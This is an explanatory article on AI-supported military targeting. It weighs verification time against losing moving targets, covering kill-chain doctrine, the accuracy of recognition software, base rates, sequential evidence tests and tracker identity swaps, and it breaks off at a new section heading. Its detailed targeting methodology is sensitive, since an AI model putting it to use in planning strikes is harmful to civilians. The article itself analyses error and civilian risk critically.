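# Verification time and target loss in AI-supported military targeting

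## From an AI flag to a strike

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching each one to a suitable weapon or other response. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for the early part of this work. Software scans drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted communications, and marks people, vehicles or buildings as possible targets; each mark is an AI flag. Verification is the checking that follows a flag, to establish that the target is who or what it appears to be and that attacking it would be lawful.

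Verification takes time, and a moving person or vehicle may disappear from view before it is finished. A check that brings in new evidence makes an attack on the wrong person less likely. How much an extra minute reduces that risk, or raises the risk of losing the correct target, depends on the stage of the process at which it is added.

Soldiers call that process the kill chain. The US version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The fullest public account of it is in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the American services. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) keeps the same order and adds an "exploit" step after the attack. The US Army plans its own strikes in four steps (decide, detect, deliver, assess), and its *Army Targeting* (2023) lists the six-step chain as an alternative. ALSSA's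 *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) gives more detailed American procedures for targets that appear at short notice, but its distribution is restricted, so outsiders know the general doctrine better than the working rules.

### One van, six steps

Suppose an army is looking for the commander of a rocket unit, who often travels in a grey van. A drone is filming a road, and software flags a van on it.

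This is the find step, and software can do much of the work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes models that recognise weapons, vehicles and soldiers in live sensor feeds, and platforms such as Palantir's MetaConstellation that combine satellite, radar and social-media data. Palantir claims its platform can also alert operators when conditions they have defined are met. A person then decides whether the van deserves a closer look, knowing only that it resembles the commander's. In US doctrine the van is so far an "emerging target", meaning a detection that meets enough criteria for somebody to evaluate it. Staff may match it to a target they have already planned for, open a case for immediate action, pass it to the planners for later, keep looking, or drop it and if necessary put it on the no-strike list of protected people and objects.

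The main identity check comes in the fix step. Operators point further sensors at the van to establish what it is, who is inside and exactly where it is. Software can compare a face with a database or match a phone signal to the video. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a facial recognition system for such comparisons, but Wood and colleagues say its reliability is unclear. An analyst judges whether the evidence meets the standard the commander has set. If it does, the staff have a positive identification, the military term for an identification good enough to permit an attack. At about the same time, they get a precise location and an estimate of how long the van will remain open to attack, its "window of vulnerability".

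The track step begins when the van drives on. Computer vision can follow it from one frame to the next while an operator watches, switches between sensors and revises the estimate of the time left. The crew rely on its being the same van with the same man inside, without identifying the commander again, and they can infer this only while observation is unbroken. NATO therefore treats tracking as the way to maintain positive identification, and also to learn how nearby civilians normally behave. If the van enters a tunnel and the crew lose sight of it, they have to treat a grey van coming out of the far end as unidentified. When a track breaks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the staff to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step as well.

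In the fourth step, confusingly called "target", officers decide whether to attack and by what means. They validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may fire) and any special restrictions. They also estimate the harm to bystanders, clear the area of friendly forces, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer who wrote on the subject for the Modern War Institute, would have software pair weapons with targets and time the attack, but would leave judgements on necessity, proportionality and the rules of engagement to people.

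This step can take a long time because it has many requirements, and staff may start it before the earlier steps are complete. Most of its questions don't concern identity. A lawyer can correctly confirm that the rocket commander is a lawful target without learning whether he is in the van. However, NATO's definition of validation includes the accuracy and credibility of the sources, which gives reviewers a reason to reopen the identification if they have time.

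In the engage step, the crew receive the order and fire. US doctrine requires "combat identification" before the attack, which means characterising the object accurately enough to support the decision to engage it. The crew must keep doing this throughout the engagement in case something changes, for example if the man gets out of the car or a second car pulls alongside. Software may guide the weapon.

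The assess step comes last. Image-analysis software can help estimate the damage, and after a confirmed miss a commander may authorise another attack. The first assessment covers whether the weapon struck and what physical or functional damage it did, so a strike that destroys a van can be judged successful regardless of who was inside. A mistake about identity is more likely to be found in the wider assessment of the operation, where NATO calls for a mechanism to track civilian casualties.

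The six steps often overlap. An aircraft that carries both cameras and missiles may find and fix a target almost at once, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then allow for a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Some of this time is saved without losing accuracy, since a radio call to clear airspace doesn't help identify who is in a van. But some may be saved because fewer people and sensors check the identification, which can reduce accuracy.

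Crifasi's article for the Modern War Institute calls time the most compelling measure of AI's performance in targeting, and cites Israel's Gospel and the US Project Maven as signs of a desire to speed up the targeting cycle. A faster find step leaves more of the window for checking the target's identity, but the commander may instead use the time saved to strike sooner or to strike more targets.

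### Planned targets and targets that appear

Armed forces distinguish deliberate from dynamic targeting, mainly by timing. In deliberate targeting, planners develop a file on a known target, validate the target, place it on a list and either schedule the attack or hold it ready "on call". Dynamic targeting deals with opportunities that arise during current operations, usually within the present 24-hour period. Some of these are known targets that nobody had selected for that day, and others are unexpected.

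The rocket commander could fall under both headings. If planners have already built a file on him and approved an attack in principle, he is an on-call target. The planning is then deliberate, but the execution is normally dynamic once the van appears. The planners have largely settled who he is and what he does, questions that take time to answer, and the staff on duty have to establish that this is his van and that he is in it. With an unanticipated target, the staff on duty must do all of this at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both methods, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before they attack it, as long as the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements.

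The time-sensitive target is a narrower category. *Joint Publication 3-60* defines it as a validated target so threatening or important that the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in an operation, commits intelligence and weapons to it or diverts them from other work. It may need an immediate response because it poses, or will soon pose, a direct danger to friendly forces or noncombatants, or because it is valuable and will be available only briefly. Mobile ballistic missiles are the standard example. The force knows they exist but not where they are. Only the joint force commander may put a target in this category.

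The label changes how much risk a commander will accept. Under US doctrine, commanders weigh the danger to civilians and their own troops against the danger of leaving the target alone. They are expected to tolerate more risk when attacking weapons of mass destruction in a major war than when attacking targets in a limited operation. For the gravest threats, NATO contemplates engagement immediately upon detection, within the law of armed conflict. It still expects the commander to set minimum requirements for positive identification beforehand, which may include several sensors or sources, for instance in a city.

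NATO's sample table of time-sensitive targets ranks them by priority. A loaded missile launcher within range of allied forces is to be attacked at once with any available asset. A hostile political leader ranks lower and is to be dealt with as soon as possible without disturbing priority targets already on the list. NATO also wants commanders to keep the number of such categories small, because giving too many targets priority defeats the purpose of ranking them.

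### How a case can end

The van's story has five possible endings that matter here, and extra time affects them differently.

| Outcome | What happens | Effect of more time before a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Correct strike | The weapon hits the lawful target that the crew identified | May turn into a lost target |
| Wrong strike | The weapon hits someone or something that was not the lawful target the crew took it for | Less likely, if the time brings new evidence |
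| Target lost | Reliable knowledge of the target's whereabouts ends before anyone strikes or decides not to | More likely |
| Strike rightly withheld | Checks rule the target out, or leave too much doubt to justify an attack | More likely, if the time brings new evidence |
| Last known location struck | The identification was right, but the man has left | More likely, unless someone keeps watching the place |

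An unnoticed target loss is easily mistaken for a failure to identify the target. Imagine that the van stops at a house and the right man walks in. The drone leaves to refuel, approval arrives forty minutes later, and the strike destroys the house after he has left by the back door. The result for the family inside is the same as in any other wrong strike, but every check on the man's identity was sound. Another hour confirming his identity would have made things worse, whereas checking the house again might have prevented the strike.

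Whether a commander was right to withhold a strike depends on what he could know at the time. If he knew only that a van was the right colour, he was right to hold fire, even if the rocket commander turns out to have been driving it. Such cases, like lost targets, may leave little more than a log entry, while a wrong strike causes casualties and sometimes leads to an investigation. Any public record of outcomes is therefore likely to cover wrong strikes more fully than withheld strikes or lost targets.

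### Two reasons for haste

Reviewers hurry for different reasons, and a short review does not by itself reveal which reason was at work.

Escape pressure is haste caused by the risk that this particular target will disappear. The van is four minutes from a tunnel, and a second drone that could film the driver's face is six minutes away. If the commander waits, he will probably lose the van. Delays unrelated to identification also lose targets. In *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, Rodriguez (2024), a US Army warrant officer, writes about the cell where a division coordinates its air and ground fires. He blames long coordination times there for the loss of valuable targets, and blames the delay on staffs who neglect their planning documents. On his account, better preparation would save minutes without shortening anyone's check on who the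 target is.

Volume pressure is haste caused by having more flags than reviewers have time to check. Suppose a reviewer has 120 flagged buildings to check in an eight-hour shift, which gives her four minutes for each. If new software doubles the number of flags, she has two minutes for each. The buildings don't move, so she could study any one of them all day without risk of losing it if she had no others to check.

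A reviewer was under escape pressure if a stationary target would have allowed more time, and under volume pressure if a shorter queue would have. Both can act on the same case, as when the van's flag waits behind thirty others while the van approaches the tunnel. The official categories do not determine which pressure applies. Reviewers of a deliberate target list can be under heavy volume pressure, while a dynamic targeting cell with a single van to watch may be under none. The label "time-sensitive" is also ambiguous, because it includes targets that are urgent because they are dangerous, such as a launcher about to fire, whether or not they can move.

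### Software that recommends and weapons that choose

The software described so far only makes suggestions. Such decision-support systems process data to assist a person who decides, and simpler forms have existed since the 1970s. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and engages targets itself. Wood and colleagues also discuss intermediate "last mile" systems, which have only limited autonomy or take over when the link to the operator fails. They argue that criticism of one type of system does not automatically apply to another, and this is also true of criticism about haste. A person reviewing a decision-support system's suggestions can hurry or take her time, whereas with a fully autonomous weapon, any human verification has to happen before activation, when people choose where, when and against what to release it.

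In decision support, a person decides, at least formally, whether an AI flag leads to a strike. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, makes human approval a fixed requirement for any recommendation that would affect weapons. Each such recommendation must also come with a justification that the officer can trace back to the data.

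*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues against taking too much comfort from such an approval step. Data fusion and intelligence analysis often determine which targets a force hits. If AI agents take over those stages, human judgement may have lost most of its influence before anyone is asked to approve a strike. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often this happens. It does identify what an approval step needs to work, which is an officer who can see the evidence behind the recommendation and has time to examine it. Traceable justifications of the Brazilian kind provide the evidence but not the time. The reviewer with two minutes per building could open the underlying video, but she would probably have to move on before she had watched it.

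## How an identity is confirmed and what the time buys

To verify a target, staff may have to identify the type of object, identify the individual, and determine whether the law permits an attack on that individual. A clear picture would identify the grey van's type in seconds. It would confirm that the rocket commander was inside only if it showed his face. Even then, it could not show what he does for his unit or whether he has just surrendered.

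Some attacks don't need all three answers. An enemy tank is normally a lawful target whoever is driving it, so knowing the type is almost enough. Whether a man in ordinary clothes in an ordinary van is a lawful target depends on who he is and what he does, and the type reveals almost nothing about either.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practises the steps separately. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes exercises in which soldiers identify and locate possible targets, then narrow the list to the lawful ones. They use Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven, the AI programme the Pentagon launched in 2017.

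### The evidence and the time it takes

Staff cannot answer all of these questions with a single sensor, so they combine sources. In the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, they had to combine four or five feeds of overhead imagery with intercepted communications, reports from human sources and news of friendly and hostile fire, according to Beckett's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (2020). By 2024, US Central Command's version of Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS.

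Public accounts seldom give a time for a single check. The right-hand column below therefore lists what the time depends on.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the time depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Video and other imagery | Type of object, its movements, sometimes a face or number plate | Seconds with a clear view; otherwise, how soon a camera can get one |
| Intercepted calls and messages | What somebody said, sometimes who was speaking | When the person next communicates, then translation |
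| Phone location | Where a particular handset is | When the phone next connects to a network |
| Human sources | A name, a role, who is in a building | How soon a handler can reach the source, and how old the news is |
| Pattern-of-life observation | Where a person sleeps, whom he meets, who else uses a building | The length of the routine: at least several nights to learn where he usually sleeps |
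| Check against the no-strike list | Whether a place is on record as protected | A short look-up, once the location is exact |

Several of these sources identify only something that belongs to the person. A phone signal from the van shows that the commander's handset is inside, but his nephew may be carrying it. Linking the man to the phone takes separate evidence, which can go out of date. The no-strike list and the files behind it can also go out of date. After a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, Military Times reported that people who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN the coordinates came from old intelligence that did not show the school.

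Most of the public figures are for the whole approval process. A US general quoted by Beckett recalled that each target in the campaign against Islamic State took "multiple days of coordination" with other American agencies and the Iraqis. One officer counted at least seven bodies that vetted a target, and another said that different bodies repeated the same intelligence reviews and estimates of civilian harm. The strike cell at the US embassy in Baghdad eventually created a quicker route, which it called "Planned Dynamic", that allowed a strike in as little as three hours. Beckett's evidence is thin, since it comes from interviews with five officers and a few secondary accounts. It also covers speed but not the error rates of the two routes, so it cannot show how much protection the longer one gave.

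Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that before such platforms analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If he was roughly right, putting every source on one screen could give a reviewer far more evidence per minute. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it reports measurements of speed and staffing, not the error rates needed to test whether rigour was maintained.

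### How accurate the flags are

Image recognition mainly identifies the type of object. Its accuracy depends heavily on how closely new images resemble its training data.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested networks on images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and in any weather. On the standard benchmark of ten military vehicles, a modern network identified 99.1% correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network on the remaining strip of ground. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, because the ground around each type of vehicle looked alike in the training and test images. Earlier researchers had found the same flaw. This flaw weakens arguments like that of Beckett, who cites a network's 99.55% score on 2,420 radar images as evidence that such software suits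 target identification.

A newer benchmark contains images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five settings. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on new images from the settings in its training data and 22.8% on images from other settings. Blanking out the background raised the second score to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar backgrounds caused some of the errors. Choosing among 40 models is much harder than telling a van from a tank, and 22.8% is still about nine times the rate of guessing. But a force that tested this network only in familiar settings would expect about 3 errors per 100 images, when the rate in unfamiliar settings would be about 77.

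Accuracy also depends on the angle of view. It averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in the training data, and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees. In another test, the training data included images from the test angle for most vehicles but not for a few. At the 45-degree gap, the network identified those few correctly 9% of the time and mislabeled most of their images as vehicles it had been trained on from the test angle. If military libraries have similar gaps, a civilian truck that is missing from the library may be identified as a military one.

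In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military video from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, with tanks and cars in one class. The best reached an average precision of nearly 30%. Average precision combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and it also penalises badly placed outlines, so this score does not mean that 30% of detections were right. None of the detectors had been trained on this kind of military footage, so the result probably understates what a purpose-built system can do. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still necessary.

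Finer distinctions between targets bring more errors. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated radar images mistook 20.4% of T-72 tanks for the similar T-62. Counting both as "main battle tank" gave an overall accuracy of 92%. That confusion would be harmless in most attacks, but it would matter if one side in the area had T-72s and the other had T-62s.

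The best-known accuracy figures for a fielded system are out of date, because they describe Maven as it was in 2024 or earlier. Military Times reports that Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributes the numbers to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, but does not say when the test took place or how many and what kinds of objects it included. Other accounts from the period are consistent with the drop in bad conditions. Soldiers told Probasco that performance fell as the weather changed. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson recalls that the first algorithms the US used to support Ukraine were not adapted to snow or tanks, so developers retrained them overnight.

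The 18th Airborne Corps retests its software every 90 days against a baseline from 2020. Its deputy commander still gave the Maven Smart System a "C" in 2024, according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since then, but gives no accuracy figure for the version in use in 2026.

A program's confidence cannot replace such tests. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting system that reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, which he blamed on the training data.

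Accounts of Maven's first months in the field seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book on the project in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong. They may be describing different sites or versions of the software. Both figures could also be true of the same software, because accuracy and the share of detections that are correct are different quantities.

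### When real targets are rare

Suppose software scans 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are fighters, and flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. That produces 900 correct flags and 990 false ones (1% of 99,000), so only 48% of the people it flags are fighters, even though it classifies 98.9% of the 100,000 correctly. The 10% error rate reported for Israel's Lavender system could be the share of fighters missed, the share of civilians flagged or the share of flags that were wrong, and these have very different consequences.

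The false flags outnumber the true ones because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to one. If half of the 100,000 were fighters, the same software would produce 45,000 true flags and 500 false ones, and 99% of its flags would be right. This reasoning is behind an argument Manson has heard from people planning for a war in the Pacific. They would accept a cruder algorithm in a closed-off stretch of sea because they assume that civilian ships have had time to leave and whatever remains is hostile. The argument depends on that assumption, since a few dozen fishing boats would raise the share of false flags even if the software stayed the same.

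Suppose a reviewer checks each of the 1,890 flags in the first example against evidence independent of the software's, such as an intercepted call, and passes 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. Then 810 fighters and 99 civilians remain flagged, and the true share rises from 48% to 89%. The reviewer also rejects the flags on another 90 fighters, who are let go.

If the reviewer instead looks again at the footage that produced the flag, she may repeat the software's mistake. Suppose her check still passes 90% of the true flags but now passes 60% of the false ones. She is left with 810 fighters and 594 civilians, so only 58% of the remaining flags are true. Both reviews may take the same time and be recorded as second checks.

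### How much evidence is enough

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. It compares two hypotheses, here "this is the target" and "this is somebody else". After each observation, the analyst divides its probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total. Evidence for the target raises the total and evidence against lowers it. The analyst confirms the target when the total reaches an upper threshold, drops the case when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise keeps looking.

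The thresholds depend on the errors that the commander will tolerate. If α is the share of non-targets that the test may wrongly confirm, and β the share of true targets that it may miss, Wald's approximations are:

upper threshold = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower threshold = ln(β / (1 − α))

With 10% of true targets missed and 5% of non-targets confirmed, the upper threshold is ln(0.90 / 0.05) = ln 18, or 2.89. Cutting false confirmations to 1% raises it to ln(0.90 / 0.01) = ln 90, or 4.50. The lower threshold changes only slightly, from −2.25 to −2.29.

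In the previous example, a real target is nine times as likely to pass the independent check as anybody else (90% against 10%), so each pass adds ln 9, or 2.20, and each failure subtracts the same amount. The looser standard requires two more passes than failures, which would take a real target about 2.4 checks on average. The stricter standard requires three more, which would take about 3.7 checks. If each check took five minutes, the stricter standard would add about six minutes, which is longer than the van has before it reaches the tunnel.

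Wald's error rates apply to the people who go through the test, and they can make it look more reliable than it is when few of those people are targets. For example, the software's original flag was 90 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian (90% against 1%). That is evidence of ln 90, which equals the stricter threshold, yet 52% of the flags were wrong. If the test starts afresh with people already flagged, about half of them fighters, evidence of ln 18 makes a person about 94% likely to be a fighter, and evidence of ln 90 about 99%. Staff who apply the rule therefore need an estimate of the share of real targets among the cases they receive.

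### Why longer watching may add nothing

The sums above treat every check as independent, but repeated looks at the same thing seldom are. A drone filming at 30 frames a second takes 1,800 pictures of the van in a minute, nearly all of them the same, and if the roof hides the driver in the first frame, it probably hides him in the last. For a similar reason, Shaya chose not to split radar images randomly between training and test sets. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, so a random split would have tested the network on images almost identical to those it was trained on.

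Software can also treat related evidence as independent. Crifasi's article for the Modern War Institute describes a study of AI targeting methods that rejected "naive Bayes", a simple technique that treated a target's speed, altitude and heading as unrelated pieces of evidence and multiplied them together. An aircraft coming in to land is low, slow and lined up with a runway at the same time, so a program that counts these as three separate clues will assign too high a probability to its answer.

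Suppose staff put the 1,890 flags through three checks that they wrongly believe are independent. They expect about one civilian to pass all three (990 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second and third checks reuse data from the first, and so each pass 60% of the civilians who reach them, about 36 civilians pass all three, along with 656 fighters. In Wald's terms, the staff have credited each target with 6.59 units of evidence but have only 3.01, well short of the stricter threshold they think they have passed.

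Seven bodies vetted targets in Iraq and Syria. If they all read the same file and repeated the same estimate, their seven approvals gave little more assurance than one. But if some had records or contacts that the others lacked, the extra days could have brought in new information.

Human review of AI flags can also add little evidence. Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The analyst is usually looking at the same image the software has just processed, and she sees its answer before forming her own. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If an analyst would have approved the label whatever the image showed, her approval is equally likely for a target and a non-target. The likelihood ratio is then one and its logarithm is zero, so the approval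 should add nothing to the running total of evidence. Human review can still add a lot when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, for instance that the road leads to a wedding.

More time can make an identification worse because of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. If the crew think the van belongs to the rocket commander, they will tend to see a stop at a house as a meeting and a man loading boxes as a man loading rocket parts. If these events are just as common among shopkeepers, they carry no weight in Wald's test, but the crew will still count them as evidence. The longer the crew watch, the more such events they will see, so an innocent driver can look more suspect with every hour of ordinary errands. This happened in Kabul in 2021, before a US drone strike killed the driver.

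A crew can guard against this by asking each time how often an ordinary person in that district would do the same thing. That takes some knowledge of the district, which is one reason to observe its normal life before a particular van is under suspicion. The crew can also use the time to look for evidence that might prove them wrong. Ten more minutes above the van's roof probably won't provide any, but moving the drone to see through the windscreen might take as long and could show that the person inside is someone else.

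## How a moving target is lost

A drone that moves to see through the windscreen has to keep the van in view on the way. Shan and Zhang found in *JitTrack* (2026) that tracking software often confuses one object with another while the camera is turning or shaking, so the crew can lose the van while trying to identify the driver.

The crew may lose sight of the van altogether, which they will notice. They may instead start following the wrong van, perhaps without ever realizing it.

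### How software follows a vehicle

Tracking software works through a video one frame at a time. The tracker in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui and colleagues, 2026) follows a common pattern. A detector first draws a box around each vehicle in the frame and gives the box a confidence score.

Next, the software predicts where each vehicle it is already following should be now. It uses a Kalman filter, a method of combining predictions with imprecise measurements. The filter estimates the van's position and speed, and how wrong each estimate may be. To predict, it moves the estimated position forward at the van's last known speed and increases the uncertainty, since the driver may have braked or turned.

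The software then matches the new boxes to the predictions. Chou and colleagues score each possible pairing on how far the new box is from the predicted position, how much it overlaps the predicted box, and how similar the vehicle looks to its earlier images. The software rules out boxes that are too far away and chooses the set of pairings with the best total score.

Finally, the filter updates its estimate with the matched box. Suppose it predicted that the van would be 100 metres along the road, with a typical error of 4 metres, and the box puts it at 106 metres, with a typical error of 3 metres. The filter weights each in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error, so the measurement gets 16 / (16 + 9), or 64%, of the weight. The new estimate is 103.8 metres, with a typical error of 2.4 metres, which is smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement.

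If no box matches, the filter keeps predicting without a new measurement, and its uncertainty grows with every frame. Chou and colleagues' tracker deletes a track after 30 missed frames in a row, which is one second of video at 30 frames a second. A vehicle that reappears later gets a new number. In their test footage, four vehicles kept their numbers after passing behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof. A fifth was out of sight for 50 frames and got a new number.

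A longer memory would let the software recover more vehicles, but it would also produce more wrong matches, because the prediction would cover a wider area. Chou and colleagues consider a wrong match between similar neighbours worse than a missed one. Biologists who film animals from drones make a similar choice. In the data used by *Movement based social interactions with label uncertainty* (2026), an animal that left the picture and could not be confidently recognised on its return got a new label, so one animal could have several. When a target gets a new label, a drone crew has to repeat the identification, which takes time, but a wrong match can transfer the rocket commander's identification to a shopkeeper.

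### How far a target can get during a gap

A person watching the screen remembers the van for longer than one second and will usually recognise it when it comes out from behind a tree. Once nobody has seen it for a few minutes, the main difficulty is the size of the area where it could be.

If the filter's estimate of speed is wrong by 2 metres a second, its predicted position will be wrong by 360 metres after three minutes, even if the van never turns or changes speed. If the driver can do as he likes, the outer limit is a circle whose radius is the van's top speed multiplied by the length of the gap. For a van that can travel at 50 km/h, the limits are:

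| Gap | Furthest distance | Area, any direction | Area, square street grid | Length of a single road, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8 km | 2.2 square km | 1.4 square km | 1.7 km |
| 3 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 square km | 12.5 square km | 5 km |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 square km | 139 square km | 16.7 km |

The search area grows with the square of the time, so it is about eleven times larger after a ten-minute gap than after a three-minute gap. On a single road with no turnings, the length of road to search grows only in proportion to the time, and it halves if the van cannot have turned round.

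A city's streets narrow the search much less. A van that can drive only north-south or east-west could be anywhere in a diamond instead of a circle, which is about a third smaller. The crew needs to search only the streets, but if there is one every 200 metres in each direction, the three-minute diamond contains about 125 km of them. Slow traffic may narrow the search more than the street layout does. At an average of 20 km/h, the van would drive only 1 km in three minutes, and the diamond would shrink to 2 square km.

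The crew also have to recognise the van when they find it. If there is one grey van per square kilometre, the three-minute circle contains about 20 and the ten-minute circle about 218, and the crew have to treat each one as unidentified. A van chosen at random from 218 is much less likely to be the right one than a van chosen from 20, so reaching the same level of confidence takes about one more independent check of the kind described earlier. The crew also have eleven times as many vans to check.

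A man walking at 5 km/h gets only 250 metres away in three minutes, so the circle he could be in has a hundredth the area of the van's. But he can enter any building in that circle, where an overhead camera will not find him.

### The loss rate

The longer the crew track the van, the more likely they are to lose it. The simplest model assumes a constant loss rate, λ, which is the chance per minute of losing a target that the crew are still tracking. The chance that they still have it after t minutes is:

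S(t) = exp(−λt)

At a loss rate of 0.1 per minute, the crew have a 90% chance of still tracking the van after one minute, 61% after five and 37% after ten. The average track lasts 1/λ, or ten minutes, but half of all targets are lost within seven.

A force could estimate its loss rate by dividing the number of targets it lost by the total time it spent tracking. For example, twelve losses in 240 minutes give a rate of 0.05 per minute. The total must include time spent tracking targets it never lost, or the rate will be too high.

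A constant loss rate is a poor assumption when the risk of losing the target rises at a predictable moment. Suppose the rate is 0.02 per minute during four minutes on the open road, then 1.2 during a minute in a tunnel. The chance of still having the van is 92% at the tunnel entrance and 28% at the exit. A constant rate of 0.256 per minute gives the same 28% after five minutes, but only 36% at the entrance. An officer using that average would think four minutes of checking would probably lose the van, when the real risk was 8%. He might strike in the first minute and give up three more minutes of observation that carried little risk.

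If the rate changes, staff can add up the risk minute by minute and use the total in place of λt in the formula. For the tunnel, the total is 4 × 0.02 + 1.2, or 1.28. Staff might raise the rate for a crowded market or a sharp turn by the drone, and lower it for a parked van. If the drone has to leave for fuel in twelve minutes and nothing can replace it, the chance of keeping the target falls to zero at that point.

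Averaging loss rates over different kinds of target can also mislead. Suppose half of a force's targets are on open roads, with a loss rate of 0.02 per minute, and half are in dense streets, with a rate of 0.3. The average rate is 0.16 at the start. After ten minutes, the crews have lost nearly all the targets in dense streets, so the average rate for the remaining targets is below 0.04. An analyst who saw only the averages might conclude that crews become less likely to lose a target after the first few minutes, although the loss rate for each target never changed.

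### An unbroken track on the wrong van

Tracking software gives each track a number, which *Mathematical Representation of Multitarget Systems* (2022) calls a "tentative identifier" and distinguishes from the identity of the physical object. When similar vehicles come close together, the number can end up on the wrong one. Suppose the commander's van goes under a bridge beside another grey van, and two grey vans come out. The software can locate both precisely and continue both tracks without a break, but it may have swapped their numbers.

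In *The Identity Management Problem*, a survey of research on this difficulty, Guibas points out that sensors may observe a vehicle's position far more often than anything that reveals its identity. Researchers distinguish "mixing events", when objects come close enough to be confused, from "evidence events", when a sensor picks up something about an object's identity. Mixing makes the crew less sure which object is which, and evidence can make them more sure again.

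Suppose the crew were 95% sure that the commander was in the van on track A before the bridge, and there is a 70% chance that the software did not swap the tracks under it. The chance that he is on track A is now 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. There is a 28.5% chance that he is on track B, and a 5% chance that the crew were wrong about him from the start. On the logarithmic scale used in Wald's test, passing under the bridge has removed 2.26 units of evidence, slightly more than the 2.20 that one independent check added. More checking beforehand could not have prevented this, because even if the crew had been certain of the commander before the bridge, they could be only 70% sure of track A after it.

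After a man's track mixes with several others, the track he started on can be among the least likely to be his. Jiang's *Identity Management Problem* gives an example in which track 1 mixes with tracks 2, 3 and 4 in turn. If the odds are even each time, a man who started on track 1 has a 1 in 2 chance of being on track 2, 1 in 4 of being on track 3, and 1 in 8 of being on each of tracks 1 and 4. A crew that kept its camera on track 1 throughout would probably be watching somebody else.

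Evidence about one vehicle can help identify another. If a second camera shows that the driver on track B is a stranger travelling alone, the chance that the commander is on track A rises from 66.5% to 93%. By then, as Guibas notes, the two vehicles may be far apart, so the most useful place to look may be outside the picture the crew are watching.

The calculation soon becomes too large to do in full. Ten vehicles can be assigned to ten tracks in 3,628,800 ways. Guibas and his colleagues therefore proposed a "belief matrix", a table of the chances that each identity belongs to each track, which needs only 100 entries for ten vehicles. Each row and each column has to add up to one. When two tracks mix, the software blends their columns. When new evidence changes an entry, the software rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to one again. The table leaves out some information,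 such as how the chances for one pair of vehicles depend on those for another. *The Identity Management Kalman Filter (IMKF)*, by Schumitsch, Thrun and colleagues, goes further and combines the estimates of identity and position in one filter.

Chou and colleagues' tracker instead chooses one set of pairings in each frame and continues from it. *ARC-SORT* (2026) criticises trackers for making this choice when objects cross, "at the moment of worst evidence". Its method stores the appearance of both objects before they cross, keeps comparing them afterwards, and swaps their numbers if the evidence persistently favours the other pairing. That could distinguish a grey van from a white one, but two grey vans of the same model may differ too little for the comparison to help.

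People can make the same kind of mistake. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, volunteers followed four or five moving targets among identical shapes. Even when they tracked the targets successfully, they were poor at recalling which was which. An operator watching several vans might know which ones were suspect without remembering which one held the commander.

An exchange under the bridge is a target loss because the crew no longer reliably know where the commander is. Their log will still show an unbroken track, so a loss rate calculated from such logs will be too low. The officer who approves the strike may also see only that the crew confirmed the target twenty minutes ago and have followed it since.

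### Following a phone

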